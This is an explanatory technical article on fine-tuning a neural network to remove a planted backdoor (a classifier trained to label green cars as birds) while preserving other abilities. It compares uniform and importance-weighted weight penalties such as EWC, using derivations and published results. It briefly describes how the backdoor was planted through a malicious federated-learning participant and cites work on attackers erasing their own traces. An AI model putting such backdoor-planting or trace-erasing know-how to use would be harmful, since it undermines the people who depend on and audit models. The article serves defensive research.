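# Uniform and per-parameter penalties in fine-tuning that removes one behaviour and keeps the rest

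## What constrained fine-tuning tries to keep and to change

Fine-tuning is further training of a neural network after its main training. Developers mostly use it to add something, such as a new task, but they can also use it to remove a behaviour. The difficulty then is to leave the rest of the model unchanged. Constrained fine-tuning addresses this by adding a penalty to the training objective that grows as the model's weights (the stored numbers that determine its outputs) move away from their starting values. A uniform penalty applies the same strength to every weight. An importance-weighted penalty sets a separate strength for each weight, usually higher for those that matter more to the model's useful abilities. Researchers have proposed several ways to set these strengths and often report that they help. Judging those reports requires knowing what the penalty is for and what a fair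 comparison would look like.

In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) trained an image classifier to label green cars as birds. They were studying federated learning, where many participants train one joint model without sharing their data, and they acted as a malicious participant. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, contains 30 pictures of green cars. They trained on 27 of these labelled "bird", mixed with correctly labelled pictures, and kept three for testing. Right after the attack, the joint model called almost every green car a bird, while its accuracy on everything else had not dropped. Suppose the model's owner has found this defect, wants to remove it, and has some pictures of green cars available.

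The targeted behaviour is classifying green cars as birds. The retained task is everything the model should still do as well as before, including recognising red cars as cars and birds as birds. This targeted behaviour is a backdoor, a behaviour that someone has trained into a model to appear only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Here the trigger is a natural feature, the colour of the car. In other attacks it is a small patch of pixels that the attacker pastes into the image.

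Benign accuracy and attack success rate measure how well a repair has worked. Benign accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that the model labels correctly. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor still produces the attacker's chosen label. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024) excludes test images that truly belong to the attacker's chosen class from the attack success rate, because that label is correct for them and so isn't evidence of a backdoor. The paper also reports recovery accuracy, the share of triggered inputs that the model labels correctly after the repair. For example, if a repaired model labels green cars as trucks instead of the attacker's chosen "bird", its attack success rate is zero, but it still mislabels the cars.

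### The loss, term by term

An image classifier computes a probability for each class through millions of multiplications and additions involving its weights. Training uses a measure of how bad the output is, called the loss, which is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the desired label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The gradient of the loss has one entry per weight, equal to the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight alone increased slightly. Gradient descent lowers the loss by repeatedly moving every weight a small step in the direction opposite to its entry. Fine-tuning is the same procedure starting from the trained model's weights. In constrained fine-tuning, these starting values are also the anchor weights, from which the penalty measures distance.

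To remove the green-car habit, the owner needs a term in the loss that falls as the habit weakens. One common choice is to show the model green cars with the corrected label "car" and lower the loss in the ordinary way. The other is gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the pair "green car, bird" by putting a minus sign in front of the term. Ascent requires no correct answer, which matters more for text than for cars, because it is not obvious what a language model should produce in place of a biography it has memorised. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes substitutes such as invented facts or the reply "I don't know", and reports that models trained towards such replies tend to give them to commonsense questions as well.

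A removal term alone can damage the rest of the model, because the same weights serve many purposes. So the owner adds the ordinary loss on retain data, meaning examples of the retained task with their correct labels. The penalty on distance from the anchor weights comes on top. Together they give

$$L(w) = L_{\text{removal}}(w) + \mu\, L_{\text{retain}}(w) + \lambda\, D(w, a)$$

where $w$ stands for the current weights, $a$ for the anchor weights, $D$ for a distance between them, and $\mu$ and $\lambda$ for the strengths of the last two terms. Alam, Lamri and Maniatakos (2023), in *Get Rid Of Your Trail*, arrive at this loss in just these steps, with the green-car backdoor as one of their cases, though their setting is that of an attacker covering his own tracks. Their removal term is gradient ascent and their distance is the L1 distance.

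### Two distances, and a limit in disguise

The L1 penalty adds up how far each weight $w_i$ has moved from its starting value $a_i$, $\sum_i |w_i - a_i|$. The L2 penalty adds up the squares of these movements, usually with a factor of one half, $\tfrac12\sum_i (w_i - a_i)^2$. Weight decay, the standard L2 penalty in machine learning, instead pulls weights towards zero, and so away from what the network has already learned. *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks* (Li, Grandvalet and Davoine, 2018) tested both penalties on the distance from the starting weights, using networks learning a new image task from limited data.

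The difference between L2 and L1 penalties is easiest to see with a single weight. Let $d$ be its movement from the anchor, and suppose that near the anchor the removal and retain terms together are approximately $-gd + \tfrac12 hd^2$. Here $g$ is the initial pull on the weight, taken as positive, and $h$ is the curvature, which reduces the benefit of further movement as $d$ grows. Without a penalty, the weight settles at $d = g/h$. With an L2 penalty of strength $\lambda$, it settles at $g/(h+\lambda)$. With an L1 penalty, it settles at $(g-\lambda)/h$ if the pull exceeds $\lambda$, and otherwise stays exactly at the anchor.

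Put in some numbers, with $h$ and $\lambda$ both equal to 1. A weight with a pull of 4 moves by 4 without a penalty, by 2 under L2 and by 3 under L1. A weight with a pull of 0.5 moves by 0.5, by 0.25 and not at all. So at equal curvature L2 shrinks all movements in proportion, whereas L1 subtracts a fixed amount and freezes the weights with little pull on them. Li and colleagues accordingly place the L1 penalty between the L2 penalty and the older practice of freezing part of a network outright. In both forms as they stand here, a unit of movement costs the same in every weight, whatever that weight does for the retained task, and this is what importance weighting sets out to change. (Li and colleagues also tried a weighted version, based on an average of squared gradients known as the diagonal Fisher.)

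Instead of a penalty, the owner could set a hard limit, minimising the removal and retain terms while keeping the weights within some radius of the anchor weights. This is the same constraint in another form. Write $F(w)$ for the sum of the removal and retain terms, and suppose that $w^*$ minimises $F(w) + \lambda D(w,a)$. If any other weights $w$ were no further from the anchor than $w^*$ and had a lower $F$, their total would also be lower, and $w^*$ would not be the minimum. The penalised solution is therefore also the best solution within a radius equal to its own distance from the anchor. A stronger penalty means a smaller radius.

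The reverse claim is that for any given limit, some penalty strength reproduces it. This holds under mild conditions when $F$ is convex (bowl-shaped), but can fail for neural networks. Training also need not reach the exact minimum. Still, it is useful to think of $\lambda$ as setting how far the weights may go. You can't tell that distance from the value of $\lambda$ alone, because it also depends on the data, the network and the definition of $D$.

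### Why retain data are not enough

Fine-tuning needs a penalty as well as retain data because whoever repairs a model often has only a small part of the original data. With plentiful data, the penalty might be unnecessary. *Machine Unlearning* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2024) describes the ideal as a model retrained from scratch on everything except the unwanted examples. Such retraining needs no penalty, but it takes a lot of compute.

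In their survey, Dunnett and colleagues tested sixteen repair methods with 2, 10 or 100 clean images per class, or 20 to 1,000 images in total for CIFAR-10. The network that Alam and colleagues use for the green-car case has about 9.7 million weights. With so many weights and so few images, a great many settings of the weights fit all the retain data, including some that do badly on other images. With fewer clean images, three of the four best fine-tuning methods in the benchmark lost markedly more benign accuracy, and the effect was smaller for the fourth. Dunnett and colleagues attribute this to overfitting and call for methods that constrain the weights themselves. That inference is reasonable, but their benchmark did not test it. They left out the one method in their survey that penalises distance from the original weights, because it requires knowledge about the trigger that owners normally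 lack.

Gradient ascent adds another problem because it has no natural stopping point. In training on corrected labels, the loss on "green car, car" cannot fall below zero, and its gradient shrinks as the probability of the right label approaches 1. The loss that gradient ascent increases has no upper limit. Once the probability of "bird" has fallen to 0.01, the backdoor is practically gone, but the objective keeps improving as the probability falls to one in a million, where the loss is 13.8, and beyond. The steps don't get smaller either. Zhang and colleagues show that, for a simple linear classifier, the gradient on an example the model has already unlearned stays roughly constant in size. They prove that in such a setting the weights can drift from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps.

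Zhang and colleagues found that gradient ascent leads to what they call catastrophic collapse. They tested it on TOFU, a benchmark of invented author biographies that a language model has learned and must then forget. When the task was to forget one per cent of the authors, ascent did best at the sixth gradient step, after which both forgetting and general ability fell drastically. The same happened when they added a retain term, so the retain data alone did not prevent the collapse. Stopping early is hard to rely on, because the best step varied from case to case with no discernible pattern.

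A distance penalty resists the change that ascent makes to a weight, and its form determines how strongly. In the linear case, ascent pulls on the weight with a nearly constant force $g$. An L2 penalty resists with a force $\lambda d$, which grows with the distance $d$ the weight has moved, so the weight stops at $d = g/\lambda$. An L1 penalty resists with a force $\lambda$ at any distance, so the weight keeps moving if $\lambda$ is less than $g$ and never moves if $\lambda$ is greater. In networks with many layers, the ascent term can grow faster than the squared distance, so even an L2 penalty does not guarantee that the weight stops. This may be why practitioners also use stopping rules. Alam and colleagues, for example, end their removal once the backdoor works no more often than a random guess would, which is 10 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10.

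The other remedy is to change the removal term itself. Zhang and colleagues replace the ascent loss with $(2/\beta)\log(1+(p/p_0)^\beta)$, where $p$ is the current probability of the unwanted answer, $p_0$ is its probability under the starting model, and $\beta$ is a positive setting. This loss cannot fall below zero, and its gradient shrinks once $p$ is far below $p_0$. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) attributes the method's greater stability to that lower bound. The weights still drift, but the drift grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. Wang and colleagues mention bounding the loss and restricting the update as ways to lessen the collapse, but regard eliminating it as an open problem.

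### Comparing two methods at equal removal

A small penalty strength $\lambda$ lets the weights move far, which removes the backdoor but tends to lower benign accuracy. If $\lambda$ is very large, the weights hardly move, and the model keeps both its accuracy and its backdoor. Each method therefore gives a curve of attack success rate against benign accuracy, with one point for each value of $\lambda$.

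The following numbers are invented. The model starts with an attack success rate of 95 per cent and a benign accuracy of 92 per cent. Method A uses a uniform penalty, while B and C use two different importance-weighted penalties. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then the benign accuracy, in per cent.

| Penalty strength | Method A | Method B | Method C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 / 86.0 | 10 / 89.0 | 10 / 90.0 |
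| 3 | 10 / 89.0 | 30 / 90.5 | 30 / 91.0 |
| 9 | 30 / 90.5 | 60 / 91.5 | 60 / 91.6 |

With the strength set to 3 for all three methods, B's benign accuracy is 1.5 points higher than A's, and C's is 2 points higher than A's. But B also leaves the backdoor working three times as often as A does. B's column is A's column moved up by one row, as would happen if B's weighting had only tripled the overall strength of the penalty. A matched-removal comparison first tunes each method until it removes the targeted behaviour equally well, and then compares benign accuracy. At an attack success rate of 10 per cent, A and B both reach 89 per cent and C reaches 90, so B has no advantage over A, while C keeps a real advantage of one point.

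Published results often leave this open. Dunnett and colleagues found two methods that had a lower median attack success rate than plain fine-tuning but lost more accuracy. These methods could have better curves, or they could be further along much the same curve. Zhang and colleagues plot each method at its own peak of forgetting, so the methods are compared at different levels of removal. This does not obscure the ranking for forgetting ten per cent of the authors, because only their method with a retain term forgot to a meaningful degree, and it also preserved general ability well. The ranking is harder to read at one per cent, because some rival methods also forgot adequately and the new method's general ability was only competitive with theirs.

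Settings other than the penalty strength also move a model along its curve or onto a different one. When Zhang and colleagues raised the weight of the retain term from 0 to 5, general ability rose throughout, while forgetting improved up to a weight of 2 and then got worse. There was no trade-off below 2, so a method tested with a weight in that range would look worse than it is. Learning rate and number of steps need the same care. Reporting several levels of removal also helps, since two curves can cross.

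Researchers can do this matching because they planted the backdoor and can measure it. The owner of a suspect model usually has no triggered inputs, as Dunnett and colleagues point out, and so can tune only for benign accuracy. Tuning for that alone would select the strongest penalty available and leave the backdoor intact. Even in the laboratory, the match can be rough. Bagdasaryan and colleagues measured their green-car backdoor on 1,000 rotated and cropped images made from three held-out photographs, so a difference of a few per cent on that test means little.

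Alam and colleagues ran their removal method with an importance-weighted penalty and with a uniform one, on the green-car backdoor and three others. The weighted penalty left a lower backdoor accuracy in every setting. They set the penalty strength to 3 in both versions, but their importance weights have no fixed average, so the same setting may impose quite different amounts of constraint. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of the weighting from that of a stronger or weaker penalty.

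## Why one penalty strength for all weights is wasteful

The experiment by Alam and colleagues does not show whether the weighting itself helped, but there is a good argument that weighting can help. A uniform penalty treats a change of a given size the same in every weight. If some weights can change a lot without affecting the retained task and others cannot, the penalty is too strong for the first group and too weak for the second. Fine-tuning then damages the retained task more than is necessary to achieve the same removal.

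In a simplified picture of the green-car backdoor, one unit responds to car shapes and feeds a second unit that responds only to green cars. The second unit raises the score for "bird". Weakening the car-shape unit would weaken the backdoor, but the network needs that unit to recognise every other car. Weakening the connection from the green-car unit to "bird" would also weaken the backdoor, with almost no effect on the network's other behaviour. A uniform penalty penalises both changes equally, so fine-tuning makes some of each.

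### The premises

The argument needs five premises, and each one supports a different step.

1. Weights differ in what a change costs the retained task. If they did not, separate strengths would all come out the same.
2. The owner can estimate these costs. Without this, a better penalty would exist but nobody could write it down.
3. The costs add up weight by weight, so the damage from moving two weights together is the sum of the damage from moving each alone. This is why a penalty with one term per weight is enough.
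4. More than one set of weight changes achieves the removal. This gives the penalty something to choose between.
5. The changes stay small. This allows simple formulas for the damage and for the removal, because close to the anchor a smooth curve looks like a straight line or a parabola.

In a real network the estimates contain errors, and the premises about additivity, choice and small changes can each fail. Working out what follows when all five premises hold still shows how large the gain could be and what it depends on.

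### How large the gain can be

Let $d_i$ be the movement of weight $i$ from its anchor. If the original training brought the retained loss close to a minimum, that loss has almost no slope at the anchor, and a small movement raises it by roughly

$$R = \tfrac12 \sum_i a_i d_i^2$$

where $a_i$ is the cost of moving weight $i$. (The letter $a$ stood for the anchor weights earlier. Since $d_i$ already measures distance from them, the letter is free for this use.) For the removal, take the model's preference for "bird" over "car" on pictures of green cars, measured as the difference between the two scores. Let $g_i$ be the rate at which this preference falls as weight $i$ moves. Removing the backdoor to a given level then requires

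$$\sum_i g_i d_i = c$$

Many different movements satisfy this equation, and the penalty determines which of them fine-tuning ends up with. At the solution, it must be impossible to lower the penalty by moving one weight a little less and another a little more while keeping the removal the same. This means that the slope of the penalty for each weight has to be proportional to $g_i$. The slope of the uniform penalty $\tfrac12\sum_i d_i^2$ is $d_i$, so it gives movements proportional to $g_i$. The best penalty is the damage $R$ itself. Its slope is $a_i d_i$, so it gives movements proportional to $g_i/a_i$. Scaling both solutions so that they reach the same $c$ gives

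$$R_{\text{uniform}} = \frac{c^2}{2}\,\frac{\sum_i a_i g_i^2}{\left(\sum_i g_i^2\right)^2}, \qquad R_{\text{best}} = \frac{c^2}{2}\,\frac{1}{\sum_i g_i^2/a_i}$$

and the uniform penalty therefore does more damage by the factor

$$\frac{R_{\text{uniform}}}{R_{\text{best}}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i a_i g_i^2\right)\left(\sum_i g_i^2/a_i\right)}{\left(\sum_i g_i^2\right)^2}$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $(\sum_i u_i v_i)^2$ is at most $(\sum_i u_i^2)(\sum_i v_i^2)$. Setting $u_i = g_i\sqrt{a_i}$ and $v_i = g_i/\sqrt{a_i}$ shows that the factor is never below 1. It equals 1 only when $a_i$ is the same for every weight that contributes to the removal.

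Both solutions reach the same $c$, so the comparison is at matched removal. The factor does not depend on the level of removal or on the overall strength of the penalty, since multiplying every $a_i$ by ten leaves it unchanged. Within this model, the gain comes from the weighting alone.

Suppose two weights contribute equally to the removal, so $g = (1, 1)$, but moving the first does 100 times as much damage as moving the second by the same amount, so $a = (100, 1)$. Let $c = 1$. The uniform penalty moves both weights by 0.5, and the damage is $\tfrac12(100 \times 0.25 + 0.25)$, or about 12.6. The best penalty moves the first weight by about 0.01 and the second by about 0.99, which reduces the damage to 0.495, so the uniform penalty does 25.5 times as much damage as the best one.

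If only the weight that is more damaging to move contributes to the removal, then $g = (1, 0)$. Under either penalty, that weight has to move by 1 and the other stays where it is. The damage is 50 in both cases, so the factor is 1. The weights still differ as much as before in how damaging they are to move, but weighting gains nothing because there is no choice about which one to move.

Between these two cases, the factor depends on how much $a_i$ varies among the weights that the removal can use. It equals the average of $a_i$ times the average of $1/a_i$, both weighted by $g_i^2$. If the weight with the larger $a_i$ in the example has 10 per cent of the total $g_i^2$ instead of half, the factor drops from 25.5 to 9.8. With 1 per cent, it is about 2. If every $a_i$ lies between $m$ and $M$, the factor is at most $(m+M)^2/(4mM)$, by Kantorovich's inequality. This limit is 1.125 when $M$ is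 twice $m$, about 3 when it is ten times $m$, and 25.5 when it is a hundred times $m$. The first example therefore shows the largest benefit that weighting can give when $a_i$ varies over a hundredfold range.

The effect of a uniform penalty also depends on how the weights are scaled. Many networks use units that pass on positive inputs unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. In such a network, multiplying all the weights entering a unit by 10 and dividing all those leaving it by 10 doesn't change any output, but it does change the result of a uniform penalty. The weighted sum of $a_i d_i^2$ doesn't have this problem, because each $a_i$ changes to offset the rescaling of $d_i$.

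The derivation leaves out the retain term, which already provides some of the per-parameter weighting. If the retain data represent the retained task perfectly, a retain term of strength $\mu$ adds $\tfrac12\mu\sum_i a_i d_i^2$ to the loss. With a uniform penalty of strength $\lambda$, each weight then moves in proportion to $g_i/(\mu a_i + \lambda)$. In the first example, with $\mu = 1$ and removal still at $c = 1$, the damage is 0.50 for $\lambda = 1$, 0.83 for $\lambda = 10$ and 5.9 for $\lambda = 100$. A weak uniform penalty combined with good retain data is therefore already close to the optimum of 0.495. The uniform penalty becomes wasteful when it has to provide most of the protection, as when the owner has only a few dozen images.

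But an owner who estimates each weight's importance from those same few images will miss much of what the retain term misses. Weighting helps most when the estimates come from more data than the fine-tuning can use. This is normal in continual learning, where importance-weighted penalties for neural networks first became popular.

### Elastic weight consolidation

Continual learning means training one network on several tasks in turn. Each new task tends to overwrite what the network learned before, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed elastic weight consolidation (EWC) as a remedy. Once the network has learned task A, they compute the diagonal Fisher on A's data, which gives one value $F_i$ for each weight. They then train on task B by minimising

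$$L_B(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i d_i^2$$

Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a set of springs that tie the weights to their old values, with stiffer springs for the weights that matter more to task A. $F_i$ takes the place of $a_i$, because near a minimum the Fisher information matches the second derivative of the loss. They also argue that there is probably a good solution for task B close to the one already found for task A, because many settings of a large network's weights perform equally well.

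The weighting also follows from Bayes' rule, if one treats training as a search for the most probable weights given the data. When the data for the two tasks are independent,

$$\log p(w \mid D_A, D_B) = \log p(D_B \mid w) + \log p(w \mid D_A) - \log p(D_B)$$

The first term on the right is minus the loss on task B, and the last does not depend on the weights. All the information from task A is therefore in the middle term, which describes how probable each setting of the weights is after learning A. Nobody can compute this term exactly for a large network, so Kirkpatrick and colleagues approximate it with a Gaussian (bell curve) centred on the trained weights and narrower for weights with a large $F_i$. The logarithm of a Gaussian is a quadratic, and this quadratic is the EWC penalty. Using a uniform penalty means assuming that the data for task A determined every weight equally precisely.

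"Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks" used permuted MNIST to compare a uniform penalty with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which sets the penalty strength separately for each weight. Each task uses images of handwritten digits with the pixels shuffled in its own fixed order. Every task is as hard as the original for a network that doesn't use the spatial arrangement of pixels, but each requires a different solution. The network had two hidden layers of 400 units and learned three tasks in turn, with 20 passes through the data for each. Without a penalty, it forgot the first task while learning the others. With a uniform penalty, it forgot much less but could not learn the second task properly. With EWC, it learned the new tasks and kept the old ones.

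The derivation predicts this pattern. But the experiment shows results for only one uniform penalty, and the list of settings does not include the strength of either penalty. If a network remembers the first task but can't learn the second, its penalty is too strong for the second task. A weaker penalty would have allowed more learning and more forgetting, and the experiment does not show how close the best compromise would have come to EWC. The other main experiment, in which a network learned ten Atari games, does not help answer this question because it compared EWC only with no penalty.

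In a smaller experiment in the same paper, Kirkpatrick and colleagues directly tested how much changes to different weights harm performance. They trained a network on a single game, added random noise to its weights and recorded the score. Some of the noise was equally large for all weights, and the rest was larger for weights with a small Fisher value, imitating the changes that EWC allows. At the same overall size of noise, the network always did better with the second pattern, whichever game it had learned. So some weights were more sensitive to change than others, and the Fisher captured some of the difference. They also restricted the noise to directions in which, according to the Fisher, the output should not change at all, but this reduced the score as much as the Fisher-shaped noise did. They concluded that their method is overconfident that certain weights are unimportant. For a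 penalty, this error is more dangerous than overestimating importance, because it allows large changes to weights that matter.

### The same comparison with tuned strengths

Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated the permuted-MNIST comparison in a replication also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. They tuned the strength of each penalty, searching from 0.00001 to 1 for the uniform penalty and from 1 to 10,000 for EWC. They also tried tasks that rotate the digits by different angles. EWC again preserved the first task best, but sometimes led to slightly worse learning on later tasks. They did not reach the accuracy of the original experiment.

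The tuning still favoured EWC. The search selected strengths of 0.01 for the uniform penalty and 1,000 for EWC. In the final runs, Loke and colleagues kept the 0.01 but raised the EWC strength to 10,000 or 20,000, depending on the task. They also set momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, to 0.6 with the uniform penalty and zero with EWC.

In the original experiment, the uniform penalty preserved performance on the first task but kept the network from learning the second. In one version of the replication, where the network randomly switched off some of its units during training, accuracy on the first task dropped sharply under the uniform penalty by the time the network was learning the third. The penalty was apparently too strong in the original study and, at least in that version, too weak in the replication. Neither study mapped how results changed across the strengths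 in between.

Taken literally, the Bayesian derivation fixes the penalty strength $\lambda$. If the loss and the Fisher are both averages over examples and the tasks are equally large, $\lambda$ should be 1. The replication used a value at least ten thousand times larger, though part of the gap may come from how the code scales the Fisher values. Even so, the derivation is a better guide to the relative penalties on different weights than to the overall penalty strength.

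McAlister, Robins and Szymanski (2024), in *Sequential Learning in the Dense Associative Memory*, ran a more careful comparison, though on an unusual network. A dense associative memory stores patterns and completes a partial pattern to the nearest stored one, so it can classify images by filling in a missing label. The interaction vertex, $n$, controls how sharply the network separates the stored patterns. McAlister and colleagues trained the network on five permuted-MNIST tasks in turn and scored it on all five at the end. For each penalty and each value of $n$, they tried 100 strengths and chose the one with the best average score. The table gives the average scores over ten runs with the chosen strengths, on a scale from 0 to 1.

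| Method | n = 2 | n = 5 | n = 10 | n = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.366 | 0.292 | 0.284 | 0.277 |
| Uniform penalty | 0.585 | 0.525 | 0.479 | 0.511 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 0.626 | 0.507 | 0.580 | 0.821 |
| Memory Aware Synapses | 0.735 | 0.594 | 0.828 | 0.827 |
| Synaptic Intelligence | 0.770 | 0.683 | 0.576 | 0.725 |
| Storing 5 per cent of old examples | 0.822 | 0.830 | 0.857 | 0.862 |

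Memory Aware Synapses and Synaptic Intelligence are importance-weighted penalties that calculate the weights differently. Memory Aware Synapses uses the average size of the gradient, and Synaptic Intelligence adds up each weight's contribution over the course of training. Both beat the uniform penalty at every value of $n$. EWC beat it clearly at $n = 20$ and by smaller margins at 2 and 10, but was slightly worse at 5. EWC also had an advantage, since its tuning used tasks of the same size as the final test, while the other methods used strengths tuned on tasks a fifth as large. (A check on the other penalties found no significant difference from retuning them.)

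Of the four continual-learning experiments described here, this one gives the best evidence that weighting can help by itself, because each penalty was compared at its own best strength. The gain also depended heavily on the choice of weights. At $n = 10$, one weighted penalty gained 0.35 over the uniform one, while the other two gained about 0.10. McAlister and colleagues suggest that EWC did so well at $n = 20$ because importance was concentrated in a small part of the network, which left the rest free to change. The derivation predicts a large gain when importance is concentrated, but they did not measure whether it was.

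Comparing the uniform penalty with EWC at equal $\lambda$ can be misleading. At $n = 2$, the best $\lambda$ was 0.0000002 for the uniform penalty and 1,100 for EWC, a ratio of more than five billion.

In the last row of the table, storing 5 per cent of each earlier task and mixing those examples into later training beat every penalty at every value of $n$. This corresponds to having a retain term, so an owner with a representative sample of retain data may gain more from using it than from choosing better weights for the penalty.

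### Uniform and weighted penalties in transfer learning

In transfer learning, a developer fine-tunes a network trained on one task to perform well on another. Only performance on the new task matters, and the penalty is meant to preserve general features that help with it. Li and colleagues called their uniform L2 penalty on distance from the starting weights L2-SP, for "starting point". L2-SP-Fisher multiplies each weight's term in this penalty by its diagonal Fisher value, as in EWC. They computed the Fisher values on the original training data.

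Their network, a ResNet-101, had learned to recognise either objects in ImageNet or scenes in Places 365, two large image collections. They fine-tuned it on a smaller set of indoor scenes, dog breeds or general objects, with 30 to 100 training images per class. They chose the strength of each penalty by cross-validation and repeated the best setting five times. They then put the original output layer back and measured how much accuracy the network had lost on its original task. Each cell below gives the figures for ordinary weight decay, L2-SP and L2-SP-Fisher, in that order.

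| New task | Accuracy on the new task (%) | Accuracy lost on the original task (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MIT Indoors 67 | 79.6 / 84.2 / 84.0 | 24.1 / 5.3 / 4.9 |
| Stanford Dogs 120 | 81.4 / 85.1 / 85.1 | 14.1 / 4.7 / 4.2 |
| Caltech 256, 30 images per class | 81.5 / 83.5 / 83.3 | 15.4 / 4.2 / 3.6 |
| Caltech 256, 60 images per class | 85.3 / 86.4 / 86.0 | 16.9 / 3.6 / 3.2 |

The Fisher weights did not improve performance on the new task. Li and colleagues had expected them to help, and recommended the simpler uniform penalty when they didn't. Their explanation is that the Fisher measures what matters to the original task, while they were only trying to do well on the new one. Consistent with this explanation, losses on the original task were smaller with the Fisher weights in all four cases.

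The losses on the original task are also the part that resembles removal, where the aim is to keep old abilities. The uniform and weighted penalties differ there by 0.4 to 0.6 points. On Stanford Dogs, both reached 85.1 per cent on the new task, so the comparison is nearly matched, and weighting cut the loss on the original task from 4.7 points to 4.2. In the other three rows, the weighted penalty also did slightly worse on the new task, and a slightly stronger uniform penalty might have produced some of the same reduction. Moving from weight decay to L2-SP, which anchors the weights at their starting values, achieved roughly 95 to 98 per cent of the total reduction in forgetting, depending on the row.

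These gains in retention are modest next to the factor of 25.5 in the worked example, although they are measured in accuracy points and the example uses loss. They may be smaller because changing each weight the new task needed did similar harm to what the model had already learned, or because the Fisher values estimated that harm poorly. Another possible reason is that cross-validation chose the penalty strengths for accuracy on the new task alone, so neither penalty was tuned for retention.

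Anchoring all weights equally can also hurt the new task. *Non-binary deep transfer learning for image classification* (2021) reports that L2-SP improved on ordinary weight decay for Caltech, as Li and colleagues had found, but did worse on datasets chosen to be unlike ImageNet. On all of those datasets, the best results mostly came from using L2-SP for some layers and ordinary weight decay for the upper ones, which gave the upper layers more freedom to adapt. This is a coarse form of weighting, with one choice per layer. It was meant to improve performance on the new task, though, and is not evidence that performance on the original task was better preserved.

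More recent work applies selective penalties to robust fine-tuning, which lies between transfer learning and continual learning. The developer adapts a large pretrained model to a new task but wants it to keep working on kinds of data that the fine-tuning does not cover. In *Rethinking Weight Decay for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models*, Tian, Huang and Kira (2024) note that large movements away from the pretrained weights make the model less robust, but a strong penalty on every weight can prevent it from learning the new task. They therefore propose penalising weights selectively.

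In *Robustness Preserving Fine-tuning using Neuron Importance*, Li, Duggal and colleagues (2024) make a similar proposal for models that combine images and text. These models can classify images from new categories without further training, but fine-tuning tends to weaken this ability. The method calculates one importance score per neuron, so many weights share a score. One version uses the scores to choose which neurons to fine-tune, and the other uses them to adjust the penalty. The paper reports improvements over earlier methods on standard benchmarks, with both small and large amounts of training data.

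Their scores, however, measure a neuron's importance to the new task, whereas EWC measures importance to the old one. In the derivation, the scores are closer to $g_i$ than to $a_i$. The best penalty strengths there are the $a_i$ and do not depend on $g_i$, since weights with a large $g_i$ already move further under any penalty of this kind. The argument for protecting weights that matter to the old task therefore does not explain why their method works. It may work because weights with little use for the new task mostly pick up noise from a limited sample, so holding them still loses nothing. Selecting which neurons to train also changes more than the strength of a penalty, so an improvement from selection would not show that a weighted penalty is better than a uniform one.

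### What changes when the aim is removal

Continual learning adds a task while trying to keep everything the network already does, but removal has to keep most of it and lose one part. *REFIT* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2021) discusses this difference for watermarks, which are special inputs that a model's owner has trained it to label in a chosen way to prove ownership later. The model has learned its main task and the watermark together, and removal should make it forget only the watermark. *REFIT* still adapts EWC, because the fine-tuning examples belong to the main task, whereas in ordinary continual learning the new examples come from a different task.

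When a network learns a new task, pulling its parameters back towards the anchor is safe for everything it knew before. In removal, the anchor contains the backdoor, so the same pull also restores the unwanted behaviour. The importance weights must therefore leave the parameters that produce the backdoor free to move, which works only if the owner computes these weights from examples of the retained task alone. If the examples include triggered inputs with the attacker's label, the backdoor's parameters will look important and the penalty will protect them.

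The Bayesian derivation can be adapted to removal by running it in reverse. Let $D_R$ be the data for the retained task and $D_T$ the data that taught the model the targeted behaviour. The aim is to find weights that are probable given $D_R$ alone, starting from a model trained on both. Bayes' rule gives

$$\log p(w \mid D_R) = \log p(w \mid D_R, D_T) - \log p(D_T \mid w) + \text{constant}$$

Maximising the left side means staying close to the trained weights, through the first term on the right, while making the targeted behaviour less likely, through the second. This is gradient ascent with a distance penalty. Strictly, the Fisher in that penalty should come from all the original data, including $D_T$. This is consistent with the advice to leave those examples out, because near the anchor the curvature of the ascent term cancels the part of the Fisher that comes from $D_T$, leaving only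 the harm to the retained task. With corrected labels as the removal term, that part doesn't cancel, so the owner has to leave the triggered examples out from the start.

Removal may be easier than continual learning in one respect. Learning a new task requires a whole series of computations that work together, whereas breaking any link in the series that produces a backdoor is enough to disable it. Removal should therefore have more solutions to choose from, which weighting needs. But the choice helps only if at least one of those links can be broken with little harm to the retained task. If the backdoor runs entirely through weights that the retained task also depends on, every solution does substantial harm to that task, and a weighted penalty can do little better than a uniform one.

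## How to measure a task's sensitivity to each weight

To break a backdoor by moving the weights that do least harm, an owner needs to estimate $a_i$, the damage that moving weight $i$ does to the retained task. In the derivation above, $a_i$ is a second derivative of the retained loss, which measures how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the weight moves. Second derivatives take a lot of computation for millions of weights, so most methods use a quantity calculated from ordinary gradients instead. Papers use "importance" or "sensitivity" for several such quantities, which can differ widely for the same weight.

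### Four measures of sensitivity

For a single weight $w$ and $N$ examples of the retained task, let $\ell_n$ be the loss on example $n$, $\ell_n'$ its gradient with respect to $w$, and $\ell_n''$ its second derivative. Suppose $N = 2$ and the gradients are +2 and −2.

| Measure | Formula | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute value of the average gradient | $\left\lvert \frac1N\sum_n \ell_n' \right\rvert$ | 0 |
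| Average absolute gradient | $\frac1N\sum_n \lvert \ell_n' \rvert$ | 2 |
| Average squared gradient | $\frac1N\sum_n (\ell_n')^2$ | 4 |
| Diagonal of the Hessian | $\frac1N\sum_n \ell_n''$ | depends on more than the gradients |

The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives for all pairs of weights, and its diagonal holds the entry for each weight alone.

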